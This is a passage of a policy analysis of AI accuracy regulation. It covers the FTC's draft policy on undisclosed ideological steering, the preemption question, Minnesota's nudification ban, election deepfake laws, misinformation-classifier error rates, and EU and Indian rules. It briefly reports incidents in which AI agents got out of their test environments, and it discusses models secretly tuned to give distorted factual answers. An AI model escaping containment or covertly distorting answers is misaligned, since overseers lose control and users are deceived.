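The FTC first argues that companies have promised the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give accurate answers within the limits of the technology. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the evidence, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

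The FTC also argues that people rely on this promise. It cites a Forbes column about Anthropic's research, according to which users accept more than 90% of answers without further fact-checking. In the FTC's view, a company breaks the promise if it secretly trains a model to give "ideologically motivated distortions" when users ask about facts. Its example is a developer who wants to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC concludes that such a company is probably deceiving consumers if it keeps advertising accuracy.

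Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists further examples, such as building in "equity" goals or avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The FTC would treat these practices the same whether a developer adopted them out of conviction, under public pressure or to comply with a state law.

Under this theory, a company does not violate Section 5 when its model makes errors because of technical limits, such as citing a court case that doesn't exist, but it might if it misrepresented how often those errors happen.

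A company can also avoid liability by telling users that its system puts other objectives ahead of what they "request and otherwise expect". The FTC wants this disclosure to be clear, prominent and persistent. A line in the terms of service or a single notice that later advertising contradicts would not be enough. The notice must be more visible the further the model departs from users' expectations.

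### Did the companies promise accuracy?

Since the 1980s the FTC has applied a three-part test for deception. There must be a representation, omission or practice; it must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was misled.

The FTC's past AI cases concerned specific claims. DoNotPay advertised a chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer. Workado said its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that its accuracy on general text was 53%. IntelliVision claimed its face-recognition software had no racial or gender bias, and the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this. Tests can prove claims like these false. "Truth-seeking" is closer to puffery, the legal term for boasts that no sensible buyer takes literally.

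In a comment that TechFreedom published, Sayyed (2026) accepts that AI companies are not exempt from deception law but doubts that the whole industry has made the same implied promise. That doubt seems right. If xAI advertises truth-seeking, that does not bind a competitor that advertises help with writing emails. The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, examined what the main providers had actually represented and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement.

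A company can also deceive by staying silent, and this gives the FTC a better argument than the slogans do. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray burning fuel at their drivers, the agency reasoned that selling a product implies it is reasonably fit for its ordinary use. A chatbot that secretly gave wrong dates for political reasons would arguably be unfit for answering questions. But the FTC did not find deception in the tractor case, because the accidents were so rare that the tractors were still fit for use. It instead found the company's silence unfair, which requires proof of substantial injury. By the fitness standard, a slight lean on a few political topics would hardly make a general-purpose chatbot unfit.

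### What users expect, and whether it matters to them

The 90% figure shows that people seldom check answers, but not what they believe about how the developer designed the model. Many requests need no checking, because users can see for themselves whether a recipe or a polite email is good enough. A survey of what users think the model is designed to achieve would be much better evidence.

Such a survey might not help the FTC on political questions. The Americans who rated models for Westwood, Grimmer and Hall already saw nearly all of them as leaning left, and someone who expects a slant is harder to deceive about it. But a company can violate Section 5 even if it misleads only a significant minority. And a user who suspects that a chatbot generally leans left may still not guess that its developer has trained it to misstate a particular historical fact.

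Materiality is easier to show. The same researchers found that Republicans became modestly more interested in using models when the answers seemed less slanted, so at least some people choose models partly by how slanted they seem. Courts also presume that an express claim is material, because companies don't usually pay to advertise things that buyers ignore.

The FTC's focus on intention is odd, because deception law doesn't normally require intent, and a model that acquired a strong lean by accident misleads users as much as one whose developer planned it. The FTC probably reads the promise as being about what the company is trying to do. A company that says it is trying to be accurate, and is trying, has told the truth even if its model fails. To prove that a company wasn't trying, the agency would need training guides, system prompts or emails, which it can demand in an investigation,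 because tests of a model's outputs rarely show what its developer intended.

The theory applies whatever the developer's politics. In the Swedish election study, Grok deviated toward Elon Musk's views on several issues. Nobody has shown that xAI deliberately trained Grok to do this. But if xAI had done so without telling anyone, while advertising Grok as a truth-seeking companion, it would fit the FTC's description at least as well as a developer preoccupied with historical injustices would.

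### Claims about a model and opinions from a model

False advertising has no First Amendment protection, so the FTC would probably answer a free-speech defence by saying it is only policing sales claims. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* observes that the FTC's legal analysis covers statements about AI models, not statements by them. Read that way, the draft is unobjectionable but adds almost nothing to existing law. The FTC could already sue a company that says its chatbot never takes political sides while secretly instructing it to.

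The distinction is harder to keep in practice, because the agency often has to judge the answers to show that the claim about them was false. In 2004 two liberal groups, MoveOn.org and Common Cause, asked the FTC to act against Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, refused. He said the agency could not assess the slogan without evaluating the news itself, and that the First Amendment leaves that job to the public.

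The same problem would arise if the FTC sued over "truth-seeking" and cited a model's answers about the death penalty, but not if it cited a wrong date or an internal instruction to falsify one. The FTC's theory is therefore safest when the question has a factual answer and a document shows that the developer intended the model to give a different one. The FTC's draft is worded less carefully, and Arnold & Porter expect companies to argue that undefined terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" give officials unlimited discretion over which outputs are acceptable.

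An order to disclose could also raise difficulties. The government can most easily require statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial." "This model follows instructions to present both sides of political questions" is a factual statement about a product, but a court would be unlikely to find that "This model puts ideology ahead of accuracy" meets that standard, because it is an accusation.

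### A hiring assistant tuned to satisfy a state law

Suppose a developer advertises an assistant that finds an employer's strongest job applicants. Colorado's new act imposes no separate duty to prevent discrimination, but the state's older laws still apply. The developer therefore tests the tool and finds that it ranks women below men. The developer considers three changes. The accuracy figures are invented.

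| Change | Rankings that match later job performance | What the FTC's theory would require |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a penalty for career breaks, which turned out not to predict performance | Rise from 80% to 82% | Probably nothing, because the tool now does what the advertising promised |
| Choose a version with a much smaller gap between men and women | Fall from 80% to 79% | Possibly a disclosure, if buyers would care about one point |
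| Add points to every woman's score | Fall from 80% to 74% | A disclosure, which would not make the change lawful |

Tuning a model to satisfy a state law doesn't always make it less accurate, as the career-break penalty shows. The developer acted because of the law, and the employer got a better tool. A notice saying that this assistant puts legal compliance ahead of accuracy would be false.

Adding points to applicants' scores based on sex is clearly steering, and an employer who paid to find the strongest applicants has a legitimate complaint. But federal law already forbids adjusting employment-test scores by sex, so a developer who disclosed the practice would be admitting to something illegal.

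The FTC's theory would apply mainly to the middle row. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* suggests that a company could satisfy both the FTC and the state by disclosing that its system ranks, for example, compliance with state law above users' expectations of accuracy. A more informative notice would read: "We chose settings that reduce differences between men and women. This changes some rankings and makes them slightly less predictive of job performance." Arnold & Porter ask whether a company could simply state that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law. The FTC has not answered. That statement would not tell an employer that the developer had given up any accuracy, so a developer that relied on it would probably be taking a risk.

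The safest place for the notice is the screen that displays the rankings, because recruiters may never read the contract and the FTC wants disclosures to persist. The developer would also need to change its advertising, because "your strongest applicants" on the home page could mislead users despite a notice inside the product. Arnold & Porter read the draft as also covering the expectations of people a company uses the system on, such as its employees. If that includes applicants, the developer would have to rely on employers to pass the notice on.

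Many developers of AI tools build on another company's model. They may not know how that company steered it, but they could still face an inquiry over the product they sell.

A reasonable employer probably would not be misled, even without notice. Employers have to obey the same discrimination laws, and most would expect a hiring tool to account for them. An employer might well care more about avoiding a lawsuit than about one percentage point of accuracy.

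### Can the FTC Act override state law?

In a footnote, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado has "materially revised" its law but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC worries that a developer may be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate, and may quietly alter the model to protect itself.

The FTC accepts that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, so it relies on implied conflict. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* reports the agency's central claim that a state law forcing an AI company to deceive customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. That is hard to dispute, but Colorado's law doesn't force companies to deceive customers. The hiring developer can satisfy Colorado by correcting its tool and satisfy the FTC by telling employers what it did. By allowing companies to cure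 deception through disclosure, the FTC has undermined its own claim that they can't obey both laws. That claim would hold only against a state that prohibited the disclosure or required the deception.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and won a state-law suit over its inadequate warning label. The manufacturer argued that federal drug law preempted her claim, but the Court held that the company could have obeyed both federal and state law by strengthening the label. The Court also refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration, which had said in the preamble to a rule that federal law preempted suits like hers. An FTC policy statement, which does not accompany a rule, would probably carry no more weight.

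Formal FTC rules can have more force. In the 1980s the FTC banned some harsh debt-collection terms, including some that state laws explicitly allowed, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, explains that the FTC wrote the rule to override state law only where the two directly conflicted. President Trump's order didn't ask for a rule, and the FTC hasn't proposed one.

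The agency could instead argue for a looser kind of preemption, which applies when a state law is an obstacle to a federal law's purpose. Arnold & Porter describes a possible argument that liability like Colorado's pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes deception more likely. This is plausible for some companies, but many other laws also give companies a motive to hide something. Courts also presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* notes that every state has its own consumer-protection law and that the FTC regularly works with the states to enforce them.

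### What the comments argued

The FTC's official notice of the draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the public until 31 July to respond.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, takes the supporting side in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer-protection issue because people use them for medical, legal and financial decisions. This is a good reason for the agency to care about hidden steering, but it doesn't establish what any company promised.

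Sayyed falls between the two camps because he endorses the FTC's general authority but questions the industry-wide promise. The R Street Institute, which has criticised both Colorado's 2024 act and the federal purchasing order, also filed a comment, *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), by Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer.

Civil-rights and consumer groups mostly object to how the FTC describes bias. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, accuses the agency of treating any attempt to correct discrimination as a loss of accuracy. That criticism is unfair because the FTC objects to departures from accuracy that a company conceals, not to corrections like removing the career-break penalty. But a nervous company might not trust that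 distinction and might stop testing for bias altogether. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft.

Other opponents focus on free speech. The ACLU (2026) argues that some, but not all, uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, summarise the comment that EFF filed with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, and argue that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

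Groups that usually disagree about regulation share several of these objections. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. The privacy group EPIC, which supports much stricter rules for AI companies, similarly argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a state AI law is not deceptive. Free Press (2026), a progressive media-policy group, agrees with Sayyed that deception requires an actual misrepresentation.

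Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that the FTC has identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer. It compares the draft to the agency's 1978 proposal to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

### No final statement and no test case

The FTC appears not to have adopted a final statement by early December 2026, and it has announced no case based on undisclosed ideological steering. No court has ruled on its preemption theory.

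The agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (30 September 2026). The inquiry seems to have little to do with political slant. It reportedly concerns how companies control AI agents, how they handle consumers' data, and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2 October).

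The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has criticised the agency for moving against AI companies before anyone proved harm. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed its settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, because he objected to punishing a developer for what its customers might do. The FTC set that settlement aside in December 2025 under his leadership. His objection is consistent with his dislike of Colorado's law, but the main example in his agency's draft is also hypothetical. It describes a company that "could be tempted" to distort its answers.

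If the FTC found that a company's undisclosed steering was deceptive, it would normally start by ordering the company to stop the deception, because it can seldom fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The company could then change the model or keep the steering and disclose it.

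## May governments require filters against false or harmful content?

Under the FTC's theory, a developer may steer its model however it likes as long as it tells users. A mandatory filter removes that choice, because the government decides which outputs people must not see. How well the government can justify the filter depends on whether the blocked outputs are unlawful in themselves or merely false.

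The free-speech group FIRE cites, as an example of unlawful content, a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person) that scammers used to pose as a company's chief financial officer. A finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million to them. The First Amendment would not protect this in the United States, because lying to get someone's money is fraud.

The First Amendment usually protects a false statement that isn't part of a fraud, a libel or some other recognised wrong. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Prosecutors had used it to charge a man who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The government could have exposed his lie by publishing a list of recipients, and most of the justices did not want to give officials a general power to punish false statements.

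| Output | Why a government might act | What a filter would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| A sexual image of a real child | It is a serious crime in most countries | Whether the image is sexual and shows a child |
| A realistic nude image of an adult who never posed for it | It violates that person's privacy | Whether the person is real and agreed |
| The wrong date for an election | Someone may lose a vote | The official date |
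| A fake recording of a candidate | Voters may believe it | Whether listeners will take it as real or as a joke |
| "Raising the minimum wage destroyed jobs" | Readers may be misled | The answer to a dispute among economists |

The case for a mandate gets weaker further down the table. In the top rows, the content has an identifiable victim, and a program can get much of the information it needs from the image itself. In the last row, the harm is uncertain, and the filter would need an official answer to a question experts still dispute. False statements about the election date are an exception, because the state sets the date and can prove it. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures.

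### Minnesota's ban on fake nudes

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Minnesota's legislature banned "nudification" technology, with 197 lawmakers in favor and one opposed. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the law prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part the original photo didn't. A company that offers photo editing can hardly comply without a filter, though the law doesn't use that word.

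The law is vulnerable partly because it has no exception for consent, even though it targets one of the least defensible uses of AI. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that it could cover people who edit photos of themselves. Minnesota's legislators had a model for a narrower law in the state's ban on sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld under strict scrutiny in 2020. The ban survived partly because it covered only people who knew, or should have known, that the person in the picture had not consented.

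The other is strict liability, which makes a company liable even if it tried hard to prevent the image and did not know about it. According to *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026), the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to use its service this way. Suppose Minnesotans request 10 million photo edits a year, and a very good filter misses one forbidden image per 100,000 edits. The company would owe up to $50 million for those 100 images. It would probably protect itself by blocking many lawful edits, such as swimwear advertisements and medical illustrations, or by withdrawing photo editing from the state. xAI told the court that it had "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok's editing features.

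In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for any obscene book on their shelves, whether or not they knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers would sell only the books they had time to inspect, so customers would lose access to lawful books as well. An AI company faces a similar problem because, although it can screen images faster than a bookseller can read, it can't judge each one with certainty.

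The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but later opposed the law. It said it had wanted victims to have remedies like those for defamation, and that the final text did not strike the right balance. A legislature could meet most of these objections by exempting consensual images and protecting companies that maintain reasonable safeguards.

### How far the lawsuit has gone

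xAI sued Keith Ellison, the attorney general, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner than almost three months after the law was signed. He also thought that the public interest favoured the state "steeply". As AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. The US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

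xAI appealed the same day. Frank declined to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended it on 2 October. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote on 4 November, and the court appears not to have decided it by early December.

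Courts usually consider the chances of success before they suspend a law, so the order suggests that the judges saw some merit in xAI's appeal. They may have been troubled by the penalties, the lack of a consent exception or Frank's reliance on delay, but outsiders can't tell which. The order is not a ruling that fake nudes are protected speech. In 2014 the same court upheld the conviction of a man who had pasted a child's face onto a pornographic picture of adults. It applied strict scrutiny and found that protecting the child was a compelling interest.

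xAI also faces the heavier burden of challenging the law as a whole, and many of the law's valid applications involve children.

### Election deepfakes in California and Minnesota

Courts have been less receptive when the content is political. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, in which an AI imitation of her voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that such manipulation should be illegal. Newsom signed two bills on the subject that September, and Kohls sued.

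One of them, AB 2839, let people sue over "materially deceptive" content about candidates and elections distributed with malice in the months around a vote. It allowed satire only with a label in letters at least as large as the biggest text in the video. Kohls showed that the label would have filled the screen in his video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025. In his view, California could have relied on less restrictive measures, such as answering false videos with true information and using existing laws against defamation and fraud.

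AB 2655 came closer to a filter mandate. It required large platforms to use "state-of-the-art" techniques to find and remove deceptive election content, and to label some of the rest. X sued, and Mendez struck this law down the same month. He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which websites aren't liable as publishers of what other people post, and did not decide the First Amendment question.

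The ruling on AB 2655 may not help AI developers much, because Section 230 covers information that someone else provides and a chatbot composes its own answers. If courts decide that a developer helps to create those answers, the developer will have to rely on the First Amendment, as Kohls did.

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread an election deepfake within 90 days of a vote, without the depicted person's consent, if the sender knows or reasonably should know that it is fake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) prints the text. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law, and in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block it during the lawsuit. Franson had waited 16 months to request an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During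 Lawsuit* (2026). The court has now left a political deepfake law in force and suspended a law on fake nudes, the opposite of what one would expect from the strength of the two cases. But the February decision was based on delay, so it reveals little about the merits.

X's separate challenge to the Minnesota election law has also stalled. FindLaw reports that a judge ruled in December 2025 that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim before anyone had enforced the law. X's First Amendment claim survived, but the court put it on hold. Alan Rozenshtein told Fortune that he was "almost positive" the law would be struck down, because the First Amendment has no general exception for false political speech. He also warned that criminal penalties give platforms a reason to remove anything that might be a deepfake.

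Voters may hear a convincing fake too late for anyone to correct it. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, when the media could not report on the campaign, a recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. This case is a better argument for a narrow rule covering the last days before a vote than for California's long window.

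### How a classifier decides what is false

A developer would need a misinformation classifier to obey a general mandate against misinformation. Older classifiers learn from thousands of articles that people have marked true or false. They find patterns that separate the two groups and use them to score new texts. But they may learn to detect style instead of falsehood, because invented stories often have more emotional headlines and clumsier prose.

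Jiaying Wu, Jiafeng Guo and Bryan Hooi tested this weakness by having a language model rewrite fake news in the style of reputable newspapers. The detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of fakes they catch with the share of their flags that are correct, fell by as much as 38%. Chatbots pose a similar problem because they write true and false answers in much the same confident tone.

Newer systems work more like a human fact-checker. Given an answer about the economy, such a system might:

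1. pick out a claim it can check, for example that unemployment doubled last year;
2. search for evidence, such as the official statistics;
3. judge whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim;
4. block, label or rewrite the answer if the score for falsity passes a chosen threshold.

Each step can fail. The system may overlook a claim, find an out-of-date page, or treat a contested estimate as settled. In a 2025 study, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. Most models performed poorly on their own. Extra reasoning made little difference, and web search helped moderately. When the researchers supplied PolitiFact's summaries, scores more than tripled on average.

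Newer models would probably do better than those. But the models did best on claims that people had already checked, whereas a government worried about an election rumour wants a verdict within hours. If officials supplied the reference material, the classifier would repeat the official position more reliably, whether or not it was true.

### What happens with a million answers

Even a classifier with good error rates can be wrong most of the times it flags an answer as false. Suppose a chatbot gives one million answers to factual questions, and 1% of them are false. The classifier catches 90% of the false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It then flags 9,000 of the 10,000 false answers and 49,500 of the 990,000 true ones, so only about 15% of its 58,500 flags are correct.

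More generally, let *b* be the share of answers that are false, *r* the share of false answers that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of true answers it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is:

*b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When false answers are rare, *f* matters much more than *r*, because it applies to a far larger group.

| True answers wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
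|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

If the developer blocks everything that the first classifier flags, users receive 941,500 answers, of which 1,000 are false. The rate of falsehood drops from 1% to about 0.1%, but the filter also blocks 49,500 accurate answers. A hospital might accept that loss for drug doses, where one wrong answer can kill and a nurse can look up a missing one elsewhere. If the government required the same filter for political questions, it would be suppressing more than five true answers for every false one.

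The developer could send the flagged answers through a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks made independent mistakes, 10,575 flags would remain and about 77% would be right. The second check would probably do worse, because models tend to misjudge the same answers.

Labelling the flagged answers is less drastic than blocking them, but labels can also mislead people. In an experiment published in 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts on whether they were true. ChatGPT correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed it less.

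### Whose true answers does the filter block?

Suppose half of the million answers favour the left and half the right, and 1% of each half are false. The classifier catches 90% of the false answers on both sides, but it wrongly flags 4% of the true left-leaning answers and 6% of the true right-leaning ones. The total is still 58,500 flags, so a report with only overall error rates would look the same. But the filter would remove 29,700 true right-leaning answers, compared with 19,800 true left-leaning ones.

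Some evidence suggests that language models lean this way. In a 2025 study, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of news outlets. In their default settings, all the models favoured liberal American outlets. The models agreed closely with one another but only moderately with human experts. A classifier that uses such ratings to choose its evidence could make the same errors repeatedly.

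Unequal numbers of flags do not prove bias, however. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US election. Those who had shared pro-Trump hashtags were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared pro-Biden ones. They had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. So a policy that treated everyone alike would still have produced unequal suspensions. In 2025 Thomas Renault, Mosleh and David Rand found that X's Community Notes, which require agreement among users who normally disagree, marked as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

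Both studies concern what people post, and neither measures how often a classifier is wrong about each side. To measure that, testers would need to have reviewers from more than one party independently establish whether a sample of answers was true, then compare how often the classifier wrongly flagged each side. No major developer appears to have published such figures for a chatbot. A legislature that required a misinformation filter without this test would not know whether it was wrongly suppressing one side's speech more than the other's.

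### Europe's duty to reduce systemic risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to manage "systemic risks", but the EU has no general requirement that chatbots tell the truth. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on elections, public security, health and minors. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

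This is closer to the duty of care in Colorado's 2024 law than to an order to install a filter. A search engine worried about election falsehoods could prefer official sources, add labels, use a classifier or redesign its ranking. But lawful false statements can still contribute to a systemic risk, so companies have an incentive to suppress some lawful speech before the Commission decides they have done too little. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the design of TikTok's "For You" feed breached the DSA because its recommendations led users into "rabbit holes".

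The Digital Services Act (DSA) now applies to ChatGPT, at least in part. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and it gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Many conversations never involve a web search, though. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. If chat does count, OpenAI would have to consider the risks from answers that ChatGPT bases on its training alone. Even if it doesn't, the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, and outside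 researchers can apply for data to check it.

Whether these duties cover Grok depends on its connection to X, which was already subject to them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission's investigation was still open when she wrote on 3 December 2026. She asks what anyone can expect on contested subjects like disinformation if the Commission cannot enforce the law against images that are almost certainly illegal.

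### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, whether or not they belong to a large platform. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, companies may not put a system on the European market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

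The European ban avoids both features that make Minnesota's vulnerable. It exempts images whose subjects consented, and it refers to adequate safeguards rather than imposing a penalty for every image that gets past them. But it is still hard to enforce against companies that ignore it. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites remained accessible in the EU after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

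*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known to host deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or inappropriate candid images. The search linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time, while 22 appeared on pages that put a nudification tool next to their name, biography or portrait. Most of the harm occurred on small sites, often based outside the EU, that the DSA's strictest duties do not cover. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but the EU has set no fixed deadline. Removal on request harms lawful speech less than a filter does, but it starts only after a victim has found the image.

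The AI Act relies mostly on disclosure to deal with content that is merely false. Developers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic images, audio, video and text, and people who publish deepfakes must generally disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for satire and art. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but the act does not require models to be politically neutral or forbid them from making false statements.

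### The European test of proportionality

European courts have no equivalent of the American presumption against laws that restrict speech based on its content. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on expression must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a recognised public interest, and go no further than necessary. A court then weighs the limit's benefit against its harm to speech. European countries can therefore ban some speech that Americans may publish, and several ban Holocaust denial.

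The Court of Justice of the EU applied the test to filters in 2022, after Poland challenged a copyright rule that in practice made large platforms screen uploads automatically. The Court upheld the rule, but only because it contained safeguards for lawful material. It warned that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it could not adequately distinguish unlawful from lawful content. It also held that platforms can't be made to block material if they would have to assess independently whether it was lawful.

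A misinformation mandate would have trouble passing that test. The classifier that blocks 49,500 true answers to stop 9,000 false ones does not adequately distinguish between them. It also has no reference files to match answers against, whereas a copyright filter can use files supplied by rights holders.

The European Court of Human Rights has also protected people who pass on false political news. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), it ruled for a man who had received a suspended prison sentence because, during an election campaign, he distributed copies of a false report that President Leonid Kuchma had died. The court held that freedom of expression covers discussion of information even when people strongly suspect it may be untrue.

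Courts can uphold a narrower law. Since 2018, France has let judges order the removal of false election news within 48 hours during the three months before a national vote. Its Constitutional Council upheld the law on condition that both the falsity and the risk to the vote are obvious. Opinions, parodies and exaggerations do not qualify. A wrong polling date might meet that standard, but a disputed claim about wages could not.

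### India's advisory and the rules that followed

India tried a much broader mandate. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a government minister said its answer violated Indian law. On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the technology ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them to ensure that their AI models did not permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process. They also had to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to the Indian public, and report their compliance within 15 days.

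The advisory did not define bias. Almost every language model is somewhat unreliable, so the permission rule, read literally, covered the whole industry. Investors and start-ups protested, and the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the rule was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report. It kept the provisions on bias and elections and asked companies to label unreliable models. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could create new duties, but companies had reason to comply because the ministry tied the advisory to the rules that shield platforms from liability for their users' content.

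India has since shifted its focus from bias to synthetic media. Its November 2025 governance guidelines are voluntary and recommend no separate AI law for now. The binding requirements come from an amendment to its internet rules, in force since 20 February 2026. Companies that offer tools for making realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results and use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful ones. Platforms must remove content within three hours of a valid government or court order, down from 36.

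Most of what these filters must stop is already illegal, such as sexual images of children and forged documents. But the rules also cover synthetic content that falsely depicts a person or event in a way likely to deceive, which could include a convincing political parody. An earlier Indian rule let a government unit identify "fake or false or misleading" posts about the government's own business, and platforms that left them up risked losing their legal protection. The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the rule, and the Bombay High Court struck it down in September 2024. India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, which include defamation and public order but not falsehood.

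## What happens where the state decides what models may say?

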